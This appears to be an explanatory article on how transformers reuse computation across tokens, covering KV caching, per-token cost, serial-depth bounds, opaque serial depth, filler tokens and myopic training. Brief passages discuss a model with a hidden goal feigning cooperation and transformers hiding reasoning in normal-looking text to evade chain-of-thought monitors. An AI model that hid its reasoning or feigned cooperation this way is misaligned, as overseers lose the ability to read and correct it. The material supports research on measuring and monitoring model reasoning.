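# How transformers reuse computation across tokens, and what per-token cost measures miss

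## What does a transformer compute at each token, and what does it keep?

Almost every large language model in use is a transformer, a type of neural network. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

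A transformer does nearly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, whether the token completes a stock phrase or gives the answer to a hard sum. At each token, it can also reuse results computed at earlier tokens. So "the arithmetic needed to produce a word" can mean only the arithmetic done at that word, or it can mean all the arithmetic that fed into it, which can be many times larger.

### The grid of positions and layers

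A transformer looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and takes account of the token's position in the sequence. A stack of layers then transforms the vector at each position. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the usual range as 12 to 96 layers or more. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers, and its vectors are 12,288 numbers long. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

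The whole computation forms a grid. Columns are positions, left to right in the order of the text. Rows are layers, with the token vectors at the bottom and the prediction at the top. Each cell holds one hidden state, and every cell follows the same rule:

$$h_{t,l} = F_l(h_{1,l-1},\; h_{2,l-1},\; \dots,\; h_{t,l-1})$$

The network computes the state at position $t$ and layer $l$ from the previous layer's states at position $t$ and all earlier positions. The function $F_l$ is indexed by layer but not by position because each layer has its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses the same ones at every position.

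Within a layer, only attention brings in information from other positions. A feedforward network then processes the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so information that an early layer adds can persist to the last layer.

Attention works like a lookup. From each incoming hidden state the layer computes a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the state with three learned matrices. It compares the query at the current position $t$ with the key at each position $j$ up to $t$, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one (the softmax function does this), and adds up the values in those proportions:

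$$\alpha_{t,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le t}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. Each layer runs many such lookups in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 128 heads in each of its 126 layers.

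The condition $j \le t$ is the causal mask. Predicting the next word would be trivial if the model had access to it, so the network sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (Boué, 2025) works through the pattern for a single head. The output at the first position is that position's own value with weight 1, and the output at the second can mix the values from both positions.

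A result can therefore move through the grid only upward, one row at a time, either within its own column or into a column to the right. Something that first appears at layer 60 of one column can't reach layers 1 to 60 of any later column. The model uses the state in the top row only for the prediction at that position, so this state can affect later columns only through the emitted token, if that token becomes part of the text.

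### One sentence, column by column

Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" to show that related words can be some distance apart. Suppose each word is one token and the model must predict the sixth from the first five. The verb has to be "are" because "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

In column 1, attention can read only "The". In column 2, an early layer can combine "The" with "keys" and record in the hidden state that this token is a plural noun and probably the subject. Columns 3 and 4 can read that state while they process "to" and "the". Column 5 starts from the vector for "cabinet", which on its own would favor "is". But a head in one of the higher layers can form a query that matches the key at column 2 and copy the value stored there into column 5. The layers above can then raise the probability of "are".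 Column 5 thus uses the information that "keys" is plural without recomputing it. The grid shows only which routes exist, so it takes experiments to find which layers and heads do this in a particular model.

The mask prevents later tokens from changing earlier columns, as another example from Jurafsky and Martin shows. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken, but if "wide" replaces "tired", "it" refers to the road. The model computes the column for "it" before either adjective arrives, and Jurafsky and Martin suggest that the state there may have aspects of both candidates. The network doesn't correct that column when "tired" arrives, so any resolution of the reference has to happen in the column for "tired" or a later one.

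### Keeping the keys and values

Earlier columns never change, so adding a token requires computing only one new column. At each layer, attention in that column uses the keys and values of all earlier positions. Recomputing these would give the same numbers, so the software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. It does not need to keep old queries, because each query is used only in its own column.

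How much a model keeps depends on its design. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model from Alibaba. Only 16 of its layers store keys and values for every token. Each of those layers stores four keys and four values per token, and each key or value contains 256 numbers, for a total of 32,768 numbers per token across the 16 layers. The other 48 layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of past tokens in a fixed amount of memory. Other models limit some layers to a sliding window of recent tokens, and the cache for those layers stops growing once the window is full, according to *Cache strategies* in Hugging Face's documentation.

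Processing a prompt and generating an answer fill the same grid in different orders. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the hardware can compute every position in a row in parallel, then move up to the next row. Engineers call this prefill. Training works the same way, with a prediction and an error at every position of a known text. In generation, or decoding, the model must finish the current column and the program must pick a token before the next column can begin.

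Computer scientists distinguish an algorithm's work from its depth. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) defines work as the total number of operations, and depth as the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. In a 96-layer transformer, processing a 1,000-token prompt has a serial depth of 96 layer-steps, while generating 1,000 tokens has a serial depth of about 96,000, because each token must wait for the one before it. The total work is roughly equal in the two cases.

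### Why the arithmetic per token is nearly fixed

A common rule of thumb is that a transformer performs two operations per parameter for each token. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic and uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Mixture-of-experts models split their feedforward layers into alternative subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so only the active parameters count. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, activates two of its eight experts for every token, so it always uses a quarter of its feedforward parameters, though which experts it uses varies from token to token.

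The rule leaves out attention, whose cost grows with the amount of earlier text. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) includes it in an estimate for a token that has $L$ tokens of context:

$$f(L) = 2N_{\text{active}} + 4\, n_{\text{layers}}\, n_{\text{heads}}\, d_{\text{head}}\, L$$

The factor of 4 comes from the multiplication and addition per dimension needed to score each query-key pair, and the same two operations for the weighted value. By Shao and colleagues' figures, a token in Qwen3.6-27B requires 48.7 billion operations before this attention term, and each position it reads adds about 393,000. With 20,000 tokens of context, attention adds about 16%. Attention would equal the rest of the computation at about 124,000 tokens, or at a shorter context in a model that used full attention in every layer.

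The formula doesn't account for how hard a token is to predict, though difficulty varies a great deal. Du, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this variation in *What Does a Token Cost?* They took correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, written by a 72-billion-parameter model, and tested which models of different sizes could predict each token from the correct text before it. A model with half a billion parameters predicted 92–95% of the tokens correctly. For each token, they then counted only the computation of the model that needed the least to predict it correctly. By this measure, the tenth of tokens that required the most computation accounted for 64–80% of the total.

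The small model always had the large model's text in front of it, so we can't conclude that nine tenths of a good answer takes little computation to produce. When Du and colleagues had the small model write the whole answer from the prompt, its accuracy was 54 percentage points below the large model's. When it started from the midpoint of a correct answer, the gap was still 38 points. The individual tokens were easy largely because of work already present in the preceding text. The small model processed that text with its own layers, so in this experiment the help came from the written words, not from the large model's stored hidden states.

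### What stored work saves

A cache can be reused for more than one answer. Hugging Face's documentation shows a program that processes the opening instruction "You are a helpful assistant" once, copies the stored keys and values, and continues from them with two unrelated questions. Reuse helps assistants that work through long tasks much more, because they resubmit a growing history at every turn.

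Shao and colleagues calculate the operations in such a turn for Qwen3.6-27B, using illustrative lengths: a prompt of 20,000 tokens, of which 18,000 match an earlier prompt, and a response of 500 tokens. The turn takes 141 trillion operations with the stored prefix and 1,081 trillion without it, so the cache avoids 87% of the computation. If someone edits the middle of the prompt so that only the first 10,000 tokens still match, the turn takes 574 trillion operations, because every state after the edit depends on the changed text. Even the 1,081 trillion figure assumes that the 500 new tokens can use the states from their own turn. With no cache at all, the model would have to process the entire context again for each new token.

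In the same example, two valid ways of counting the work per token give very different results. The marginal cost of a response token is the extra work it needs when the results for everything before it are already cached, here about 57 billion operations. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* counts this way when it interrupts a model's written reasoning to extract a provisional answer. It counts the short added prompt and at most 24 answer tokens, but not the reasoning itself. An amortized cost instead divides the work of producing a result, plus the work of reading it, among the tokens that use it. *SweetSpot* (2026), a model of energy use, similarly divides the total energy for a request by the number of output tokens, so each token's figure includes a share of the prompt. The same division for the turn without a stored prefix gives about 2.2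 trillion operations per output token, some 38 times the marginal cost.

### Two meanings of "cache"

All these savings come from caching in the engineering sense, where a machine stores numbers and reuses them instead of computing the same values again. Hugging Face's library lets a programmer turn the cache off. Generation then takes more computation, but the predictions stay the same apart from rounding.

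Transformers also reuse computation in a cognitive sense, in which one position computes a conclusion and many later positions read it. The plural subject in column 2 is one such cached conclusion. This kind of reuse does not depend on the KV cache. Without the cache, the model would recompute column 2 at every step, but column 5 would still read the result instead of deriving it. A training pass computes all the columns of a text together, so it needs no stored keys and values from earlier steps, but later columns still read earlier ones through attention.

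Hidden states can retain information about text that has been deleted from the context. Shao and colleagues built a system in which a model edits its own context. After an edit, the system keeps the stored states of the unchanged passages that follow, although the model computed them while the old text was still there. This cut computation on the server by 35% at matched performance. That result is only weak evidence that the states retain information about the old text, since the model can still use the unchanged passages themselves. Shao and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from Memento, a 2026 method that deletes a block of reasoning and keeps the states of its summary. Kontonis and colleagues, who developed Memento, found that these states retain useful information from the deleted block. These findings don't show whether a model computes the information because later tokens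 will need it (pre-caching) or for its current prediction, with later use as a by-product (breadcrumbs).

Companies that serve models care about these costs because they pay for them. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, also need to know how much computation a behavior uses, because some of them argue that training disfavors cognition that needs more computation, a preference known as a speed prior. On this view, a model with a hidden goal has to keep working out how to appear cooperative, which takes computation that a plainly cooperative model doesn't need, and training will tend to remove that extra computation. Testing this argument requires a way to measure the extra computation. Counting operations isn't enough, because two models of the same design perform the same number of operations on a token in the same context, whatever their goals.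 The measure has to capture how much of that fixed amount of computation a behavior uses, and at how many positions.

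## How much can earlier positions add to a later token's computation?

A token late in a long text can draw on results from thousands of earlier positions, so the total work behind it can be thousands of times the work done at its own position. But unless the model writes new tokens along the way, the longest chain of dependent steps can't exceed the number of layers. A short proof on the grid shows why.

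### The bound on serial depth

A layer-step is one application of the layer rule $F_l$, and $d(t,l)$ is the length of the longest chain of layer-steps ending at the hidden state $h_{t,l}$. The claim is that $d(t,l) \le l$ at every position $t$.

In row 0 the model has only looked up token vectors, so $d(t,0) = 0$. Now suppose the claim holds for every state in row $l-1$. The network computes $h_{t,l}$ by applying $F_l$ once to the states $h_{1,l-1}, \dots, h_{t,l-1}$, so

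$$d(t,l) = 1 + \max_{j \le t} d(j,l-1) \le 1 + (l-1) = l$$

By induction, the claim holds for every row. The number of positions does not affect the result because the formula takes a maximum over them, not a sum. The states in row $l-1$ can all be ready at the same moment, so waiting for a thousand of them need not take longer than waiting for one.

Total work adds up across positions. The state $h_{t,l}$ can draw on the cells at all $t$ positions in each of the $l-1$ rows below it. Including its own cell, that makes $t(l-1)+1$ cell computations. For the top state at the end of a 1,000-token prompt in a 96-layer model, the total is 95,001, while the longest chain has 96 layer-steps.

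Parallel work can still help with some problems that look sequential. Suppose a text lists everyone's manager in a company, always introducing managers before the people who report to them, and ends with a question about who is sixteen levels above Ana. Going up one level at a time takes sixteen rounds of attention. But if the column for each person already holds the name of that person's manager, every column can look up its manager's manager in one round. The next three rounds reach four, eight, and sixteen levels up, so four rounds are enough. The model has to do these lookups for everyone, although the question is only about Ana.

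Not every problem seems to have such a shortcut. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choices under uncertainty. An ordinary algorithm can solve this problem in a reasonable number of steps. Under widely believed conjectures, however, no shallow parallel computation of reasonable size can solve it, so extra positions can't make up for missing layers on problems like this.

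### Measuring depth inside a layer

Layers are a rough unit because each layer contains many smaller steps, and the amount of computation in a layer varies between designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind use circuit depth instead. A circuit here is a set of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that never form a loop. A gate can apply an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or maximum, to two numbers, or a function made of smooth (analytic) pieces to one number. The definition assumes all numbers have the same fixed precision.

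The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. Adding up $n$ numbers takes a depth of about $\log_2 n$, because the gates can add all the pairs at once, then add the results in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 numbers, this takes 10 steps instead of the 1,023 needed to add them one at a time.

Many circuits compute the same function, so the depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest one:

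$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{\text{circuits } C \text{ of size poly}(S)} \; \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P)$$

Here $S$ is the number of parameters in the network $f_\theta$. The size limit excludes a lookup table with an entry for every possible input, which could be shallow but would need exponentially many gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues separate hidden reasoning from written reasoning by marking some points in the computation as interpretable. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between such points. In an ordinary language model they mark the input and output tokens, so the measure covers one pass up the grid at the longest context. They have no exact test for interpretability. One test they suggest is whether an observer who sees only a point's content can answer questions about the model's reasoning. Another is whether training shaped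 that content mainly to resemble human text or to look good to people.

All these figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is probably intractable, but the depth of any correct circuit is an upper bound, including the circuit given by the network's own sequence of operations. How tight the bound is depends on how carefully someone looks for ways to reduce the depth. For the largest Gemma 3 model, an automated calculator gives 14,856 and a calculation by hand gives 11,662, partly because the calculator counts some additions as separate steps that a person can fold into a larger sum. The figures therefore show the most serial reasoning a model could do in a pass, not how much it actually does.

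### What a long context adds to Gemma 3 27B

The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models, has 62 layers. The hand calculation by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives this bound for a context of $T$ tokens:

$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

The second term comes from the ten layers that attend to the whole context. Each layer sums over all $T$ positions twice, once to make the attention weights add up to one and once to combine the weighted values. Each sum has depth $\log_2 T$. The other 52 layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, so the depth of their sums stops growing once the window is full. The constant 11,322 includes this fixed depth.

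At $T = 131{,}072 = 2^{17}$, the second term is $20 \times 17 = 340$ and the total is 11,662. Context length therefore accounts for less than 3% of the depth, even though there are 131,072 times as many positions as in a one-position model. A stricter accounting would also move the sliding-window sums from the constant to the share due to extra positions, since a model with one position has no window to sum over. Those sums take 20 steps in each of 52 layers, or 1,040 steps, which raises that share to about 12%.

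Most of the remaining depth comes from the width of the vectors. Each hidden state in this model contains 5,376 numbers, so multiplying it by a learned matrix involves sums of depth 13, and a layer performs several such multiplications in a row.

The total work, by contrast, grows with the number of positions. By the rule of two operations per parameter, one position takes about 54 billion operations and 131,072 positions take about 7 quadrillion, not counting attention.

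### A written token starts again at the bottom

The bound applies to a single pass. When the model writes a token, that token enters the next column at row 0, so the first layer can use a result from the top layer. By the same bound, generating 1,000 tokens therefore allows a chain of up to about 11.7 million steps in Gemma 3 27B.

This feedback channel is narrow. The model's vocabulary has 262,144 ($2^{18}$) entries, so each chosen token carries at most 18 bits. The hidden state used to choose it has 5,376 numbers of 16 bits each, or 86,016 bits, nearly 4,800 times as many. These are upper limits, and a model may use only a small part of either.

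A written token doesn't have to carry everything that later positions need, since they can also read the keys and values stored at earlier positions. The token can also change which stored results the next position looks up. But within the network, results never move from a higher layer to a lower one, so the lower layers at later positions can use a high layer's result only to the extent that the written tokens convey it. Any chain of reasoning too long for one pass must therefore go through the written tokens.

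Researchers who monitor written reasoning for signs of misbehavior rely on this argument. It implies that long chains of computation must pass through the text, but a person may not be able to understand that text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in theory hide computation in text that looks normal, and they expect that fine-tuning a model to do so would eventually work.

### Recurrence and latent reasoning

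Other designs let information move through the grid in ways the induction proof doesn't cover. In the table below, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens, $D$ the size of the hidden state and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Recurrent layers in place of attention | $O((L+T)\log D)$ |
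| Continuous latent reasoning, if nobody can interpret the vectors | $O(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Uninterpretable memory that persists between queries | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

In a recurrent layer, the state at position $t$ depends on the same layer's state at position $t-1$. A chain can therefore move to the next position within a layer as well as up to the next layer, so the limit rises from $l$ to $l + t - 1$ layer-steps. With 96 layers, the limit at position 1,000 is 1,095 layer-steps instead of 96.

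Many recent models use a milder form of recurrence whose update is linear in the previous state:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + b_t$$

If $A_t$ and $b_t$ don't depend on $s_{t-1}$, two updates in a row collapse into one of the same form:

$$s_t = (A_t A_{t-1})\, s_{t-2} + (A_t b_{t-1} + b_t)$$

The hardware can therefore combine all neighboring pairs of updates at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, a procedure called a parallel scan. For 131,072 tokens, this takes 17 rounds instead of 131,072 sequential updates. Depth is defined by the shallowest equivalent circuit, so the layer counts as shallow even when the software runs it one token at a time.

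*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to two widely used designs, Mamba and DeltaNets. Mamba has a logarithmic overhead in depth, and DeltaNets have a somewhat larger one, a power of the logarithm. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model that uses a variant of DeltaNet, has considerably more depth per layer than standard transformers, but the increase is far less than proportional to the number of tokens.

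COCONUT, a method from Meta, removes the narrow channel by feeding the model's final hidden state back in as the next input, instead of a chosen token. If nobody can interpret these vectors, 1,000 reasoning steps have 1,000 times the opaque depth of a single pass. A looped transformer also multiplies the opaque depth, but by the number of times it runs its layers before writing each token, which may be as low as two.

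Computation in latent space (in hidden states instead of words) can also be parallel. In *Thoughtbubbles*, Liu, Murty and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that can copy a hidden state partway up the grid, process the copies side by side and merge them before the prediction. The copies work like extra columns, so they add width without making the serial chain much longer. At 1.9 billion parameters, the model predicted held-out text better than a standard transformer trained on twice as many tokens, but it used more computation per token.

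For some designs, the calculated depth depends almost entirely on which points count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of tokens and revises it in up to 48 rounds, passing the draft tokens and a vector for each position from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper bounds on depth at a context of 256,000 tokens. The bound is 608,016 if the information passed between rounds is treated as opaque, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. Treating that information as interpretable lowers the bound to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the ordinary model.

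Engels and colleagues argue for the lower figure. They restricted each vector to a mixture of the few most probable tokens at its position, and performance on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks stayed the same. Most tokens with substantial probability were guesses at the final text at or near that position. Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, and they expect this kind of interpretation to work less well as models grow. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result may not hold for models trained differently.

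### Depth between points rooted in natural language

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, propose a stricter rule for which points count. Their measure, NLS depth, is the longest path that avoids all "natural-language-rooted" points. A point is natural-language-rooted if it meets three conditions. First, the model was initially pretrained to produce human-understandable output there. Second, later training has neither added new kinds of output nor taught the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data. Third, training does not send gradients back through the point. "Natural language" here also includes code, images and audio.

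Developers can apply the new rule to a model's architecture and training plan before they train it. The earlier test, whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning, requires the finished model. The new rule also reverses one of the earlier judgments. Some methods feed a weighted mixture of several tokens back into the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count these mixtures as interpretable, but Sheffield and colleagues count them as opaque because the model never encountered such inputs in pretraining. Sheffield and colleagues also count a vocabulary of invented reasoning tokens as opaque, even though each token carries only a few bits.

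They also change the circuits. A gate may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have at most $10^{26}$ gates. This fixed cap replaces the polynomial size limit, which has a definite meaning only for a family of ever larger networks. With these changes, the bound for the same one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 falls from 4,490 to 1,954. It falls because each gate does more, for instance by taking in two 16-bit numbers packed into one 32-bit value, and because Sheffield and colleagues looked harder for operations that can run in parallel. Depths from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

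Reinforcement learning may turn a model's written reasoning into gibberish, but NLS depth would still count the tokens as rooted in natural language. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that doesn't depend on how training turns out. They also say the measure is too high for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which performs a long, repetitive normalization twice in each of its 61 layers, adding 12,200 steps. Each normalization handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any hidden reasoning.

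By this measure, depth in ordinary transformers has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues find that it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, and that no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Figures for closed models are not public. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said only that the computation graphs of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, have depths within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

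### What extra width can compute

Filler tokens show most clearly how much extra positions add on their own, because they carry no information about the problem. The model doesn't have to generate them, so it can process them all in parallel. Theorists call them padding or pause tokens and study which problems a transformer can solve with them as the input length $n$ grows.

The answers refer to two classes of problems, AC⁰ and TC⁰. AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰.

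In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC⁰, the version of the class in which a simple rule generates the circuit for each input length. Earlier work had shown that such models can't solve problems outside TC⁰, but not that they can solve every problem in it. The proof assumes numerical precision that grows with $\log n$ and an idealized form of attention that splits its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. Ordinary attention can approximate this only up to a given input length.

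Their construction uses filler tokens as storage for a brute-force search. Any problem in TC⁰ can be expressed as a logical formula about positions in the input. For a formula with $k$ variables and an input of length $n$, the model uses $n^k$ filler tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. For example, to check whether a string of 100 bits contains three evenly spaced ones, the model can use one million filler tokens to represent every triple of positions. It checks all the triples in parallel, one at each token, and a later layer checks whether any of them succeeded. Expressing "evenly spaced" in this logic may take more variables, and so more tokens. The number of layers depends on how deeply the parts of the formula are nested and doesn't grow with the length of the string.

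Some problems need more depth as well. One is graph connectivity, the question of whether a path links two points in a network. Under standard conjectures it lies outside TC⁰, so filler tokens alone wouldn't be enough. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can solve it with polynomially many filler tokens if the model also repeats a block of layers on the order of $\log n$ times. More generally, with on the order of $\log^d n$ repetitions, the model can solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$, the corresponding class for circuits of depth $\log^d n$.

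These theorems don't establish that the filler tokens are necessary. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, prove that they are when precision is constant and the vectors grow with $\log n$. Such transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC⁰ with polynomially many pause tokens, but only some of those problems without pause tokens. In the construction, pause tokens represent the gates and wires of a circuit, and two transformer layers carry out one circuit layer. A transformer without pause tokens has only $n$ positions, which limits the size of the circuits it can simulate to some fixed power of $n$, and some problems in AC⁰ need larger circuits. The proof doesn't identify a practical problem of this kind.

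This strict result allows a different set of weights for each input length. When a single efficient procedure must generate the weights for all lengths, London and Kanade prove a gap only for a fixed number of layers and more than polynomially many pause tokens. With precision that grows with $\log n$, pause tokens let transformers compute every function in TC⁰, but nobody has proved that transformers without them can't. A proof would probably require progress on a long-standing open problem about TC⁰ circuits.

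A transformer of fixed depth can compute parity at every input length with polynomially many pause tokens if its precision is logarithmic, but no polynomial number is enough if its precision is constant. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that precision and depth remain the deciding factors across many variants of the model, while choices such as the type of attention matter much less.

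London and Kanade also prove that width can't replace depth in general. For any number of layers, there is a problem that a transformer of that depth can't solve with any polynomial number of pause tokens, but that some deeper transformer with pause tokens can.

All the positive results show what transformers can compute with some set of weights. Merrill and Sabharwal, like London and Kanade, construct the weights by hand, and neither pair proves that training would produce them. When London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers on parity using only the final answer as a target, accuracy never rose above chance, with or without pause tokens. The models learned the task only when training also included targets for intermediate results.

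## Is earlier work done for later tokens, or only reused by them?

Experiments before 2024 had shown that a linear readout of a single hidden state in a language model can predict tokens beyond the next one to some extent, and that changing a hidden state can alter later outputs in predictable ways. It is not obvious why a model would store information for much later tokens, because the training loss at each position depends only on the next token. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposed two explanations and a training method to distinguish them.

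### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The two explanations are pre-caching, in which the model computes something that only later positions need, and breadcrumbs, in which later positions benefit from work done for the current prediction. The distinction depends on which prediction errors shaped the computation during training. It doesn't require any intention in the model, and Wu and colleagues put "deliberately" in quotation marks when they describe pre-caching.

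In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the column for "keys" can record that the noun is plural. The next word could have been "are" or "were", so the plural already matters for the prediction at "keys", and breadcrumbs are enough to explain why the model records it. If a text instead lists random digits and then gives their sum, a running total doesn't help to predict the next random digit, so a model that keeps one while processing the list is pre-caching.

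Many cases fall between work done for later tokens and work only reused by them. A feature may help the current prediction a little and later predictions a lot, and training would then strengthen it in response to the errors at all those positions.

### Which losses train which positions

Training uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the gradient), then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. All positions share the same weights, so changing a weight affects the computation at every position.

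To separate these effects, Wu and colleagues imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$. The expected loss at position $j$, written $\ell_j$, then depends only on the copies $\theta_1$ to $\theta_j$, because of the causal mask. When all the copies equal the same $\theta$, as they do in a real model, the chain rule gives the gradient of the total loss as a double sum:

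$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

Here $i$ is the position whose weights change and $j$ is the position whose loss counts. For three positions, the terms form a triangle:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at position 1 | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2$ | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3$ |
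| Weights at position 2 | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_2$ | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_3$ |
| Weights at position 3 | 0 | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_3$ |

The terms on the diagonal improve each position's own prediction, while the terms above it improve later predictions by changing what earlier positions compute. In the sentence about the keys, the term with $i=2$ and $j=5$ measures how changing the computation at "keys" would affect the prediction of "are". If recording that "keys" is plural makes "are" more probable, this term pushes the weights toward recording it, even if doing so doesn't help predict the word right after "keys".

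A 64-token sequence has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal terms, but these counts don't measure how strong the terms are. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient at saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M, an open research model with 410 million parameters. The combined diagonal part was consistently larger than the combined off-diagonal part. Each update therefore depended mostly on immediate predictions, although a weaker signal can still build up over many updates if its direction stays consistent.

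### Myopic training

Myopic training removes the off-diagonal terms. The forward computation stays the same, so each position still attends to earlier ones, but the gradient calculation treats the earlier hidden states as constants. An error in predicting "are" can then change how column 5 looks up information and uses it, but not what column 2 computes. The later error still updates the matrices that turn an earlier hidden state into keys and values, because Wu and colleagues count those matrices as part of the later position's computation.

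The formal definition holds the weights that computed the past at $\tilde\theta$ and varies only the weights $\theta$ that compute the current position. The weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if no such variation improves the predictions, summed over all positions:

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

Minimizing the loss at each position over the shared weights would still reward preparation for later tokens, because changing those weights also changes the computation at earlier positions.

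The myopia gap is the difference between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one:

$$\text{gap} = \min_{\tilde\theta \text{ myopic}} \ell(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta) \;-\; \min_{\theta}\, \ell(\theta, \dots, \theta)$$

A small gap means breadcrumbs are almost enough for good predictions. The gap depends on both the architecture and the dataset, so the same design can have a large gap on arithmetic and a small one on news articles. Nobody can find either minimum exactly for a large network, so in practice researchers estimate the gap as the difference in loss between two trained models.

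A small gap shows that a model could do well without preparation, but a particular ordinary model may prepare anyway. For this, Wu and colleagues define the local myopia bonus of a model with weights $\theta^*$:

$$\hat{c}(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*, \theta)\big)$$

Each position keeps the ordinary model's past states but no longer has to compute anything for later tokens. The bonus is the resulting improvement in predictions. If the bonus is large, the ordinary model has been trading accuracy at the current token for accuracy at later ones.

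Wu and colleagues also prove that gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms converges to a myopic solution if the loss is smooth (its gradient never changes abruptly), strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) and "forward-biased". Forward-biased means, roughly, that the loss depends more on the weights acting at the current position than on those that produced the past. This is plausible for a transformer, where the past acts only through attention. But the loss of a deep network isn't convex, so the theorem makes the method reasonable without guaranteeing that a trained model meets the definition of myopic.

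### A task that rewards preparation

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues built a task in which preparation is never useful at the position that does it. Each sequence has 64 positions. At position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ from a standard normal distribution and a switch $z_n$, which equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The target is

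$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\, x_n$$

When the switch is off, the model only has to return $x_n$. When it is on, the model needs the sum of the sines for the ten previous numbers. The target at position $n$ never includes $\sin(10\,x_n)$, and with a small $p$ that value may never be useful. At $p = 0.01$, the chance that none of the next ten positions needs it is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%.

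A two-layer transformer could approach this task in two ways:

1. **Pre-caching.** The first layer computes $\sin(10\,x_n)$ at every position. The second layer reads the ten earlier sines through attention and adds them up.
2. **Brute force.** The first layer does nothing useful. The second layer reads the ten earlier numbers, then has to compute all ten sines and their sum in a single feedforward step.

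With pre-caching, each layer only has to approximate a nonlinear function of one number. The brute-force approach has to approximate a nonlinear function of ten numbers in one layer, which is much harder with the same number of parameters.

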